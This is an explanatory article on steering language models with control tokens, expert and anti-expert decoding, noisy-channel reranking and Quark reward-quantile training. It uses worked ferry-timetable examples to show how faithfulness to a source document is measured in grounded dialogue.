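# Steering language models through control tokens, decoding, weights and activations

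## Where a model can be steered, and how a good reply is measured

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on a large body of writing, and it picks up faults from that writing, so it may produce insults, repeat itself or make claims that no source supports. Steering means changing a trained model's behaviour in a chosen direction without changing its architecture, the fixed arrangement of layers and connections that process the text.

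Researchers have steered models away from toxic language and repetition, towards chosen styles, and towards answering from a given document without adding anything to it. The last use is well suited to comparing methods, because a reader can check each reply against the document. In *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*, Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023) ran several steering methods on the same models and data, using measures and datasets that others had built.

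### From text to probabilities

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer transforms them using the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. The intermediate results, called activations, are computed anew for every input using the same weights. Daheim and colleagues steered two versions of Google's Flan-T5, with about 250 million and 780 million weights, both small by current standards.

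The last layer produces one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Suppose the text so far is "The ferry does not run on" and the vocabulary holds only "Sundays", "Mondays" and "time", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 1 to a logit multiplies that token's odds against each of the others by 2.72, so a modest change to the logits can change which word comes next.

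The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

$$p(\text{reply} \mid \text{dialogue}, \text{document}) = \prod_{n} p(\text{token}_n \mid \text{earlier tokens}, \text{dialogue}, \text{document})$$

Picking the most likely token at each step can miss the most likely reply. Suppose a reply can start with "No", with probability 0.6, or "There", with probability 0.4. If the best continuation has probability 0.3 after "No" and 0.9 after "There", the full replies have probabilities of 0.18 and 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several of the best partial replies at each step; Daheim and colleagues kept ten. Nucleus sampling, a common alternative, draws each token at random from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities reach a set total, such as 0.6.

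Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, 2021) used the standard method for dialogue, which adjusts the weights to lower the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token of a human reply. This trains the model to reproduce the whole reply, including anything the human made up.

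Steering changes the model's probabilities, and the usual measure of how far they have moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an original distribution *p* and a new one *q* it is

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when *p* and *q* give every token the same probability. If *p* gives two tokens 0.7 and 0.3 and *q* gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.08 (with natural logarithms). It is asymmetric, so swapping *p* and *q* generally gives a different number.

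### Four places to intervene

The path from text to probabilities offers four points at which to change the outcome.

- At the input, one can add control tokens, special tokens that the model has learned to associate with an attribute of the output; this takes fine-tuning on labelled examples beforehand and costs only a few extra tokens at run time.
- At the output, one can combine the probabilities of several models before choosing each token, typically an expert fine-tuned on wanted behaviour and an anti-expert fine-tuned on unwanted behaviour; someone has to train these copies, and all of them have to run for every token.
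- In the weights, one can add or subtract the difference between fine-tuned copies of a model; this also takes fine-tuning, but the result is a single model that costs no more to run than the original.
- In the activations, one can add a steering vector, a direction usually computed from contrasting examples, while the model generates; this can leave the weights untouched, but it requires access to the model's internal state at run time.

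In the comparison by Daheim and colleagues, the methods that combined models at the output tripled the number of weights to store.

### Replies grounded in a document

In document-grounded dialogue, the model receives a conversation and a document and must write the next reply based on the document's contents. Daheim and colleagues gave their model the right document each time, so the model did not have to search for it.

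In an invented example, a document reads, "The Tarn Island ferry carries bicycles free of charge. It does not run on Sundays." A traveller asks whether she can take her bike over this Sunday. A hallucinated reply would be "The Tarn Island ferry carries bicycles free of charge. It does run on Sundays." A copied reply would repeat the document word for word. A faithful, rephrased reply would be "There is no Sunday ferry, but on another day your bike would travel free."

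A reply is faithful if the document supports all of its content. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FaithDial*, put this in logical terms: some non-empty part of the document must entail the reply, so that the reply cannot be false while that part is true. Hallucination is the opposite, and it covers true statements too. If a model adds that the crossing takes twenty minutes, the reply is hallucinated even if the crossing does take twenty minutes, because the document does not mention it. (Elsewhere in AI research "faithful" often describes whether a model's stated reasoning matches its real reasoning, which is a different matter.)

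The copied reply and the rephrased reply are both faithful. The first is extractive (it copies spans of text from the document), and the second is abstractive (it puts the content in other words). With the copied reply, the traveller, who asked about one day, gets two sentences from a timetable and has to work out the answer herself. Rashkin and colleagues ruled out pure copying because the answer to a question may follow from the document without appearing in it.

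### The datasets

Most of this work relies on *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 22,311 dialogues with 201,999 turns on 1,365 topics. Crowd workers talked in pairs. One played a curious apprentice, and the other, the wizard, could read Wikipedia passages that the apprentice could not. Before replying, the wizard chose one relevant sentence or marked that none applied. Wizards were told not to parrot the text and to make the conversation fun. Half of the test data covers topics that also occur in training, and the other half covers 58 topics that do not.

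People who try to be fun talk about themselves, and Rashkin and colleagues found first-person wording in 44% of the wizards' training replies. An automatic classifier judged that only 23% of replies followed from the chosen evidence. For *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (2022), Dziri, Milton and colleagues had two linguists check 200 replies by hand, and the linguists found 19.7% wholly hallucinated and another 42.3% partly so. Crowd workers who labelled 4,000 replies found 74.4% wholly or partly hallucinated. About half of the hallucination consisted of opinions, feelings and personal experiences, and much of the rest was extra facts, some of which may have been true.

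A model trained on such replies learns to hallucinate. The same linguists examined test replies from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, after it was fine-tuned on Wizard of Wikipedia. They found full or partial hallucinations in 81.2% of them, compared with 62% in the human data. Dziri and colleagues suspected several causes, including random sampling, which can select an unfaithful reply even when the model gives a faithful one the highest probability. They did not test these causes separately.

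FaithDial is a corrected version of part of this data. Dziri and colleagues had workers rewrite the wizard's replies so that the document supported them, without copying segments of it. In one dialogue, a wizard who claimed to love surfing became a bot that says it cannot surf and gives a fact about the sport. If the document didn't contain an answer, the wizard had to say so. The workers changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies across 5,649 dialogues. New annotators judged 94.4% of a sample of 500 edited replies faithful, compared with 20.9% for the original Wizard of Wikipedia.

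The other two datasets concern customer service. Kim, Eric and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Domain APIs*, built theirs for DSTC9, the ninth in a series of dialogue-system challenges. To existing conversations about booking hotels, restaurants, trains and taxis, they added 9,072 question-and-answer pairs that a booking database could not handle, such as whether a train accepts pets, and linked them to 938 FAQ entries. The challenge also covered the two steps before writing a reply, which were detecting such questions and finding the right FAQ entry. Kim, Eric and colleagues (2021), in a report on the challenge with the same title, counted 105 submissions from 24 teams.

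DSTC11 adds customer reviews. In *What do others think?*, Zhao, Gella and colleagues (2023) collected questions, such as whether a hotel's wifi is reliable, to which reviewers may give conflicting answers. Such conflicts make faithfulness harder to define. If one guest praises the wifi and four complain, the reply "a guest found it reliable" is fully supported by one review but still misleading.

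### Scoring a reply

The oldest measures compare the model's reply with a reference written by a human. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts the words and short runs of words that the two share. BERTScore measures similarity in meaning instead, so "bike" can match "bicycles", which BLEU would count as a miss. *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025), a paper on wildfire smoke, uses BERTScore and describes how it works. A language model turns each token into a vector, and BERTScore matches each token in the reply with the most similar token in the reference. The average of those similarities is the precision. Recall is calculated the same way from the reference to the reply, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the two.

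Both measures depend on the quality of the human reply. Suppose the wizard in the ferry case had written "I always take my bike over on Sundays, and the views are wonderful." The hallucinated reply shares the phrase "on Sundays" with this reference, while the faithful, rephrased reply shares no two consecutive words with it, so BLEU would rank the false reply higher. A steering method that lowers BLEU on Wizard of Wikipedia may therefore have damaged the model's dialogue or stopped the model from imitating invented anecdotes, and we can't determine which from the score alone.

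A second group of measures compares the reply with the document. Token F1, the simplest, combines the share of the reply's words that occur in the document with the share of the document's words that occur in the reply. BERTScore can also compare the reply with the document instead of the human reply, although *BERTScore* (2019) introduced the measure for use with reference texts.

The Critic is a classifier that labels each reply faithful or hallucinated. Its score is the percentage it labels hallucinated, so lower is better. Dziri and colleagues, who made the FaithDial dataset, trained it on 14,000 hallucinated replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and 20,000 faithful ones, many of them edits by FaithDial's workers. It was right 86.5% of the time on held-out data of the same kind and 71.6% of the time on a separate benchmark. It may be too lenient on models whose style resembles FaithDial. For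 one model fine-tuned on FaithDial, the Critic flagged 4.3% of test replies, while human raters who read 200 of the model's replies judged 23.2% hallucinated.

*Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) checks a reply against a document by comparing their answers to the same questions. A program marks the names and noun phrases in the reply, and one model generates questions that those phrases answer. A second model looks for the answers in the document. An exact match scores 1, and a missing answer scores 0. In all other cases, a third model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compares the two answers. The question scores 1 if the document's answer entails the reply's, 0 if it contradicts it, and the word overlap between the two if neither holds. The Q² score is the average over all questions. In one example, a system claimed that coffee is very acidic, but according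 to the document it is only slightly acidic. The question "What is very acidic?" scored 0 because the model found no answer in the document.

Q² separated consistent from inconsistent replies with 77.3% accuracy in tests by Honovich and colleagues, higher than the other automatic measures they tried. Some of its errors come from questions about the chit-chat in a reply. In one example, a system said that purple was its favourite colour and then described purple correctly from the document. The question "What is purple?" produced the answer "my favorite color", which does not appear in the document. For about a fifth of randomly chosen replies, the procedure generated no usable question and used the sentence-comparison model alone.

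None of these measures can penalise copying, since a verbatim copy of a document is faithful by definition. Copying needs separate measures, such as density and the longest common subsequence. *Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018), a study of news summaries, introduced density. It is usually calculated by squaring the length of each span copied from the document, adding the squares and dividing by the number of words in the reply. This gives the average length of the copied span that a word in the reply belongs to. The longest common subsequence is the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. Daheim and colleagues divided its length by that of the reply. A count by hand gives the following for the three ferry replies:

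| Reply | Token F1 with the document | Density | Longest common subsequence, share of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated ("not" left out) | 0.97 | 9.3 | 1.00 |
| Copied | 1.00 | 15.0 | 1.00 |
| Faithful and rephrased | 0.21 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

The copied reply gets a perfect F1. It would also do well on Q², since every answer taken from the reply occurs word for word in the document. The false reply, which lacks one word, has an F1 of 0.97, while the faithful, rephrased reply has 0.21. Rashkin and colleagues had identified a dropped "not" as the weak spot of word overlap. Real systems show a similar problem. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) collected human judgements on about 12,000 replies from four dialogue systems. On word overlap, BERTScore and Q², unsupported replies that copied heavily scored higher on average than supported replies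 that rephrased. Q² did separate supported from unsupported replies when both rephrased. A gain in automatic faithfulness scores therefore deserves some suspicion when density also rises.

The copying measures also have limitations. Changing one word in the middle of the copied reply lowers its density from 15 to 6.5, though any reader would still call it a copy. The common subsequence score falls only from 1.00 to 0.93. Density also grows with length, so a long copied reply scores higher than a short one. Neither measure shows whether the reply is true to the document.

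For human judgement, Daheim and colleagues had three graduate students rate 218 examples on three scales. Attributability is a yes-or-no judgement of whether the document supports everything in the reply. Cooperativeness runs from 1, for a reply that does not cooperate with the conversation, to 3, for one that acknowledges what came before and asks a follow-up question. Paraphrasing is scored 1 for substantial copying and 2 for real rephrasing. Adding "Which day would suit you?" to the rephrased ferry reply would improve its cooperativeness but lower its token F1 from 0.21 to 0.18. The human reference replies in DSTC9 contain such questions at every turn.

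Human ratings cost money, so samples stay small, and raters differ. Agreement among the three graduate students, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.61 for attributability, 0.51 for cooperativeness and 0.53 for paraphrasing. Scores also cannot be compared directly between studies. The FaithDial raters marked cooperativeness from 1 to 4, so 2.8 is a middling score on their scale but close to the maximum on the students' scale.

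## Control tokens and expert models at decoding, 2019 to 2021

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers developed two practical ways to steer a language model. One was to label the training text and let the user choose a label at generation. The other was to leave the model unchanged and use other models to adjust its probabilities during generation. The largest model that any of these groups trained had 1.63 billion weights, which is very small by 2026 standards. Their scores are now of historical interest, and a current model could respond quite differently to the same methods.

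### Labels in the training text

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model at Salesforce Research on 140 GB of text, and every sequence in it began with a control token. An ordinary language model learns *p(x)*, the probability of a text *x*. CTRL learns the probability of a text given a control token *c*:

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

Here $x_{<i}$ stands for all tokens before the *i*-th. Training proceeds as usual, with every prediction conditioned on the control token *c*. The model learns to use *c*, though nothing requires it to, because *c* helps it predict the text. For example, a star rating is far more likely in an Amazon review than in a Wikipedia article.

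Keskar and colleagues labeled each text by its source, which took almost no work. Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg books and Amazon reviews each had a token, as did each of 45 Reddit forums. Each web page began with its URL, so a user could later make up a URL containing a date or topic and get matching text.

To generate text, the user puts the chosen token before the prompt. After "A knife", the token for horror stories led to a scene with a scream and a spider, and the token for reviews led to a satisfied customer who gave four stars. Users could also stack tokens, such as by adding a rating after the token for reviews. Some combinations worked even though Keskar and colleagues found no examples of them in the training data, such as the token for a politics forum followed by a prompt that began in French.

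*DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) measured how often a control token for sentiment works, which hand-picked samples can't show. Liu and colleagues gave CTRL the token for five-star reviews and had it continue sentences from ordinary web pages. On neutral prompts, 62% of its continuations were positive, compared with 50% for an unsteered GPT-2. On prompts that GPT-2 had continued negatively every time, 19% were positive. Liu and colleagues blamed the training data, saying that CTRL had learned what five stars mean in Amazon reviews but that this did not carry over to other kinds of text.

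### Three tokens for faithful replies

Rashkin and colleagues computed their labels from the replies themselves, because a web address shows where a text came from but not whether a reply is faithful to a document. For each of the 73,571 wizard replies in their training data, a program compared the human reply with the evidence and put three tokens in front of the model's input.

- The entailment token records whether the reply follows from the evidence, as judged by RoBERTa, a language model trained to classify pairs of sentences. A reply that contradicts the evidence and a reply that merely goes beyond it get the same label, "not entailed".
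- The precision token records lexical precision, the share of the reply's words that also occur in the evidence. Rashkin and colleagues sorted the training replies by this share, split them into three equal groups and labelled the groups high, medium and low.
- The voice token records whether the reply contains a first-person singular pronoun, which a simple word list can detect.

At generation there is no human reply to measure, so the program always supplies the same three tokens: entailed, high precision, no first person.

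In the ferry example from the previous section, the hallucinated reply lacks only the word "not". It has a lexical precision of 1.00 and no first-person pronoun, so only the entailment token can distinguish it from a faithful copy. The faithful, rephrased reply shares 3 of its 14 words with the document. Its precision is 0.21, well below the training average of 0.43, so it would probably get the label "low". Always requesting high precision therefore pushes the model towards copying.

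Rashkin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and T5, the predecessor of Flan-T5, and tried each token separately. For T5, on topics that also occurred in training, the results were as follows:

| Tokens | Replies without first person | Lexical precision | Replies entailed, by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 63.9% | 44.4% |
| Voice | 99.4% | 70.7% | 65.1% |
| Precision | 63.3% | 76.1% | 60.7% |
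| Entailment | 80.3% | 77.7% | 80.0% |
| All three | 99.9% | 84.2% | 89.4% |

The voice token uses only a list of pronouns, yet it raised the share of entailed replies by 21 points. This makes sense for Wizard of Wikipedia, where much of the hallucination is personal. More surprisingly, the entailment token raised lexical precision slightly more than the precision token did. The classifier may have favoured replies that reuse the document's words, or the human replies that followed from the evidence may have tended to stay close to its wording, but the table doesn't show which.

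They also tested resampling, which needs no special training. The program draws replies from the model until one passes all three checks or it reaches ten attempts. On its own, resampling helped less than the control tokens, probably because an uncontrolled model often fails to produce an acceptable reply in ten tries.

One problem with these scores is that the same classifier labelled the training data and graded the output. Rashkin and colleagues therefore had people rate 100 test replies from each version on scales from 1 to 5, with three raters per reply. The classifier's figures in this table come from the whole test set for familiar topics:

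| T5 version | Entailed, by classifier | Faithfulness | Objectivity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 45.1% | 3.66 | 2.82 | 4.84 |
| Resampling | 74.7% | 4.14 | 3.82 | 4.77 |
| Tokens | 89.0% | 4.64 | 4.53 | 4.66 |
| Tokens and resampling | 94.0% | 4.42 | 4.30 | 4.82 |

The tokens also raised the human rating of faithfulness by almost a full point, and fluency stayed at 5.00. Relevance to the conversation fell by 0.18, which is small but statistically significant. In the bottom two rows, resampling on top of the tokens raised the classifier's score by five points but lowered the human rating of faithfulness, so a higher classifier score does not always mean a more faithful response.

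The examples show the loss of relevance. One speaker marvelled at a unicyclist and said that she herself had no sense of balance. GPT-2 with control tokens answered that unicycles "have also been used in activities similar to mountain biking or trials". Another speaker asked whether George Foreman had invented the grill that bears his name. According to the evidence, the inventor was Michael Boehm, but the steered model wrote, "yes, he did it by michael boehm of batavia, illinois". Most of those words come from the evidence and none is a first-person pronoun, but the answer is wrong and barely grammatical.

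A simpler experiment raises doubts about how much the tokens contributed. Rashkin and colleagues removed every training reply that failed any of the three checks, which left about 12,000 examples, a sixth of the data. A plain T5 trained on these examples produced entailed replies 91.9% of the time on familiar topics, which is better than the tokens alone and about two points worse than tokens with resampling. They reported no human ratings for this model, so we don't know whether its replies were also less relevant. The tokens still have one advantage, which is that users can change them to make the same model chat in the first person, something the filtered model can't do.

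### Multiplying the probabilities of three models

Control tokens only cover attributes that someone labelled before training. DExperts, the method that Liu and colleagues proposed, leaves the base model as it is and brings in an expert and an anti-expert during generation. At each step all three models receive the same text so far, and the program multiplies the base probability of each possible next token by the ratio of the other two:

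$$\tilde{P}(x_t) \propto P(x_t)\left(\frac{P^{+}(x_t)}{P^{-}(x_t)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

*P* is the probability from the base model, *P⁺* from the expert and *P⁻* from the anti-expert. The sign ∝ means that the program then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The exponent α is the steering factor. Since logits are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant, multiplication of probabilities becomes addition of logits, and programs use this form:

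$$\tilde{P}(x_t) = \text{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\big)$$

Here *z*, *z⁺* and *z⁻* are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert. The sum combines their logits token by token, so the three models need the same vocabulary.

Suppose a reply to the ferry passenger begins "On Sundays the ferry" and only three words can follow. The expert has seen faithful replies and the anti-expert hallucinated ones. With α = 1, the calculation is:

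| Next word | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Expert ÷ anti-expert | Base × ratio | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| runs | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| stops | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| leaves | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The base model favours "runs", which is false. The combination gives "stops" a probability of 0.63, higher than any of the three models gives it. With α = 0, the probabilities stay the same as the base model's. The probability of "stops" is 0.46 with α = 0.5 and 0.87 with α = 2.

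The ratio isolates the target attribute better than the expert alone does. An expert fine-tuned on polite online comments picks up their style along with their politeness. An anti-expert fine-tuned on rude online comments picks up the same style, so much of it cancels out in the division, leaving mainly the difference in politeness.

Dividing by the anti-expert's probability can also give a nonsensical token a high score. Suppose such a token has a base probability of 0.001, and the expert gives it 0.01 and the anti-expert 0.00001. The ratio is 1,000, so the product is 1, which is higher than the score of any word in the table. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues first cut the candidates down to the base model's nucleus, with the total set at 0.9, and applied the ratio only within that group.

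Their main experiment, on toxic language, used GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, as the base model. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked. With α = 2, they generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 harmless prompts and scored them for toxicity with Perspective API, a commercial classifier. Perplexity in the table measures fluency, and is low when a larger model, GPT-2 XL, gives the text a high probability.

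| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.094 |
| Further training on non-toxic web text | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.094 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.276 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.248 |
| DExperts, small pair | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.186 |
| DExperts, large pair | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.334 |

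GeDi, a slightly older method, also uses a second model at every step, but it uses that model's output to estimate how likely the text is to be non-toxic after each possible next token. DExperts reduced toxicity further, with less loss of fluency. The version of DExperts with only an anti-expert uses the base model in place of the expert, so style no longer cancels out, and its perplexity doubled.

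Liu and colleagues state that the method takes two to three times as long to run as the base model, but they measured 2.0 times for the small pair, 2.6 for a medium pair and 3.6 for the large one. Even the large pair was much faster than PPLM, an earlier method that adjusts the model's activations with a classifier's gradients. PPLM took 25 seconds per continuation and barely reduced toxicity.

Classifiers such as Perspective API tend to overrate toxicity in text that mentions minority groups, so Liu and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare pairs of continuations. The workers judged DExperts less toxic than plain GPT-2 more often than the reverse, by a margin of 10%, and found the two equally fluent. This effect is much smaller than the classifier scores showed, partly, perhaps, because the workers saw only two random continuations per prompt, whereas the classifier-based measure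 counts a prompt as toxic if any of 25 continuations is toxic.

The method also worked with little data and limited access to the model. Fine-tuning on about 650 toxic comments, which took three minutes on one graphics processor, reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. Liu and colleagues then steered GPT-3 Ada, which OpenAI offered only through an online interface. Using the probabilities that the interface returned for the top 100 tokens at each step, they cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%.

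For sentiment, experts that were each trained on fewer than 5,000 film reviews made 94% of continuations positive on neutral prompts, compared with 62% for CTRL. On negative prompts they made 36% positive, about twice CTRL's share, but using only the anti-expert made just 4% positive. Steering a model away from gloomy words doesn't by itself make it produce cheerful ones. The same could hold for faithfulness, where a model steered away from invented facts still has to produce the right facts from the document.

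DExperts became a standard baseline for later methods such as Quark, a training method from 2022. Context-aware decoding, from 2023, applies a similar subtraction to a single model's predictions with and without a document in its context.

### Noisy-channel reranking

DExperts corrects each token as it comes. Reranking waits until the model has written several complete replies and then picks one. Daheim, Thulke and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Factuality in Document-Grounded Dialog Systems Using a Noisy Channel Model*, brought to grounded dialogue an idea that had long dominated speech recognition and machine translation. By Bayes' theorem, for a given dialogue and document,

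$$p(\text{reply} \mid \text{dialogue}, \text{document}) \propto p(\text{document} \mid \text{reply}, \text{dialogue}) \cdot p(\text{reply} \mid \text{dialogue})$$

The first factor comes from a channel model, which reconstructs the document from the reply, and it is high when the reply carries the document's content. The second comes from a dialogue model that never receives the document, and it is high when the reply suits the conversation. If the document is a ferry timetable, "Have a lovely trip!" would score well on the second factor and badly on the first, because it contains none of the timetable's content. Scoring every possible reply would take too long, so an ordinary grounded model (the direct model) generates candidates by beam search. The program then raises each factor to an adjustable power, which sets the balance between them, and picks the candidate with the highest product.

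The reranker can only choose from the candidates in the beam, so its result depends on the beam size. If the direct model generates five variants of the same error, the reranker returns an error. A longer list hardly affects the direct model's own choice, because its highest-scoring candidate is usually among the first few. The reranker scores candidates differently, so its top choice may be far down the list. In *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 100 improved the noisy channel's German-to-English translation by 2.4 BLEU points, while the direct model stayed between 39.1 and 39.3. *Language Models not just for Pre-training* (2020) reports the same pattern, and Daheim and colleagues found it in dialogue.

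In *Pretraining the Noisy Channel Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021) explained why using Bayes' theorem should help even though the two sides of the equation are equal in theory. Trained models only approximate the true probabilities. After the words "there is", for example, a direct model tends to continue with "no", because "there is no" is a common phrase, even when the input lists a hotel that matches the request. Direct models also tend to produce short, generic replies. Because a generic reply fits thousands of conversations, the channel model assigns each of them a low probability given that reply, which lowers the reply's score. In tests on a dataset of bookings, the direct model's replies averaged 12.9 words before reranking and 17.5 after, compared with 16.9 for human replies.

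For faithfulness, Daheim, Thulke and colleagues compared reranking with two of Rashkin's tokens, entailment and precision, on BART, an older model from Facebook. These are the Q² scores:

| Dataset | Direct model | Reranking | Control tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| DSTC9 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The gains from the two methods add up, at least on DSTC9. The scores slightly overstate the benefit of reranking, because Daheim and colleagues chose the powers that gave the best Q² on held-out data. Word overlap with the document also rose, which could mean more copying, so they checked for copying on casual conversations in which the "document" is a short description of the speaker's persona. The longest common subsequence with the document made up 25% of the human replies and 33% of the direct model's. Giving the channel model more weight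 during generation raised this share to 38%. Control tokens had the best Q² scores on that data, but their share was 66%, twice the direct model's.

### One model or several

With control tokens, nearly all of the work comes before deployment. Every training example needs a label, and the whole model has to be fine-tuned (or trained from scratch, which took Keskar and colleagues two weeks on 256 processor cores). Afterwards there is only one model to store and run. The user can switch between the labels but can't ask for something in between.

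DExperts also needs labelled data, though far less of it, and does not require training the base model. Liu, Sap and colleagues fine-tuned the small pair in about three hours and the large pair in sixteen on a single graphics processor. The user can then change α with every request, but all three models must stay in memory while the system is in use. The small pair adds only a third to the number of weights but doubles the time per reply, and the large pair triples the number of weights.

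Noisy-channel reranking needs no labels beyond the link between each reply and its document, but it takes three models. In the larger system that Liu, Yu and colleagues built, these had 292 million weights in total, against 114 million for the direct model. Reranking made each turn only 7 to 11% slower, because the extra models run once, on finished replies. A variant that applies the channel model to unfinished replies during the beam search took 1.7 to 1.8 times as long as direct decoding. For Daheim, Thulke and colleagues, the same kind of search took up to ten times as long with a large beam, though their code was not fully optimised, and its Q² scores were no better than those of plain reranking on either FaithDial or DSTC9.

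Daheim and colleagues turned to combining weights in 2023, partly to avoid having to store and run several models. Their study also tested control tokens, DExperts and reranking on the same dialogues.

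## Reward-quantile tokens, 2022

In CTRL and in the work of Rashkin and colleagues, control tokens described text that people had written, and the labels stayed fixed during training. *Quark* (Quantized Reward Konditioning; Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used tokens to label the model's own output. It scores what the model writes, trains the model on the scored samples and then has it write higher-scoring ones. It needs only a reward function, meaning any program that turns a finished text into a number, such as a toxicity classifier. After training, Quark generates text with a single model, whereas DExperts runs three for every token. Daheim and colleagues later included Quark in their comparison on document-grounded dialogue.

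### One round of training

Training starts from an ordinary language model and a set of prompts, and proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes a continuation of every prompt.
2. The reward function scores each continuation, and the program adds the prompt, the continuation and the score to a pool.
3. The program sorts the whole pool by score and cuts it into *K* groups of equal size, called quantiles. Each quantile has its own token, from $r_1$ for the lowest scores to $r_K$ for the highest.
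4. The program puts the matching token in front of each prompt and fine-tunes the model on continuations from all quantiles.
5. The model writes again, now with $r_K$ in front of every prompt, and the program returns to step 2.

A reward-quantile token is a control token that indicates which reward quantile a training sample fell into. At inference, the model always receives $r_K$, the token for the highest quantile.

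Step 4 adjusts the weights θ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{k \sim U(1,K)}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D^k}\Big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_{t} D_{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, r_k)\big)\Big]$$

The two averages are over a quantile *k*, picked uniformly at random, and a prompt *x* with its continuation *y* from that quantile, $D^k$. The first term in the brackets is the log-probability of the continuation, given the prompt and the token. Training on this term alone would be ordinary fine-tuning with a control token. The second term penalizes drift from the original model $p_0$, which receives no control token. At every position *t*, it compares the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Because $p_0$ comes first in the divergence, the penalty is largest when the new model gives little probability to a token that was likely in the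 original. The weight of the penalty is β, which Lu and colleagues set to 0.05 for toxicity.

As an invented example, take the ferry document from the first section, which covers bicycles and Sundays but doesn't mention a café. Suppose the pool holds five replies to a question about bicycles and five to a question about the café, and the reward is a faithfulness score from 0 to 1. With *K* = 5, each quantile holds two replies:

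| Token | Rewards, bicycle question | Rewards, café question |
|---|---|---|
| $r_5$ | 0.95, 0.90 | none |
| $r_4$ | 0.80, 0.70 | none |
| $r_3$ | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| $r_2$ | none | 0.45, 0.35 |
| $r_1$ | none | 0.20, 0.10 |

The model trains on all ten replies, each with its token, and then writes ten more under $r_5$. Suppose the new bicycle replies score 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.85 and 0.75, and the new café replies 0.65, 0.62, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. The pool now has twenty replies, four per quantile. As the model improves, the lowest score in the top quantile rises, here from 0.90 to 0.92, so the old reply that scored 0.90 moves down and trains under $r_4$.

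Lu and colleagues built Quark from parts that others had developed. The control tokens come from CTRL. The idea of putting the desired reward in the input comes from the Decision Transformer, a 2021 reinforcement-learning method in which the model predicts actions that achieve that reward. The Decision Transformer learns from a fixed set of recorded runs and spreads rewards over many steps, whereas Quark keeps producing new samples and gives each text a single score. The KL penalty comes from earlier work that trained language models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. That work subtracted an estimate of the divergence from each text's reward, while Quark computes the divergence exactly at each token. PPO also trains a second model to predict the reward and compares each sample's result with that prediction. Quark uses the ranking instead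 of the prediction.

### What the top token selects

Bayes' rule shows what the model should write under the top token if it has learned the pool perfectly and the penalty plays no part:

$$p(y \mid x, r_K) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\; p(r_K \mid x, y)}{p(r_K \mid x)}$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the distribution of continuations in the pool. The factor $p(r_K \mid x, y)$ is 1 if the continuation lies in the top quantile and 0 if it doesn't. Conditioning on $r_K$ therefore removes every continuation below the cut-off and scales up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor. In the first round of the example, each bicycle reply has probability 0.2. Under $r_5$, the two best have 0.5 each and the other three have 0. The difference between the two best replies' rewards, 0.95 and 0.90, has no effect because both replies carry the same token.

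This helps explain how a steered model can stay fluent. In the first round, the pool consists of the original model's own output, so the text that remains after selection is still text that the original model could have produced.

The denominator, $p(r_K \mid x)$, is the share of a prompt's continuations that reach the top quantile. For the café question it is zero, so the formula is undefined. The program ranks replies across the whole pool, so a prompt whose replies all score low may never appear in training with the top token. The café question still hasn't appeared with it after the second round, because its best reply has improved to 0.65 but the cut-off has risen too. When a passenger later asks about the café, the program puts $r_5$ in front of a kind of question that appeared in training only with lower tokens.

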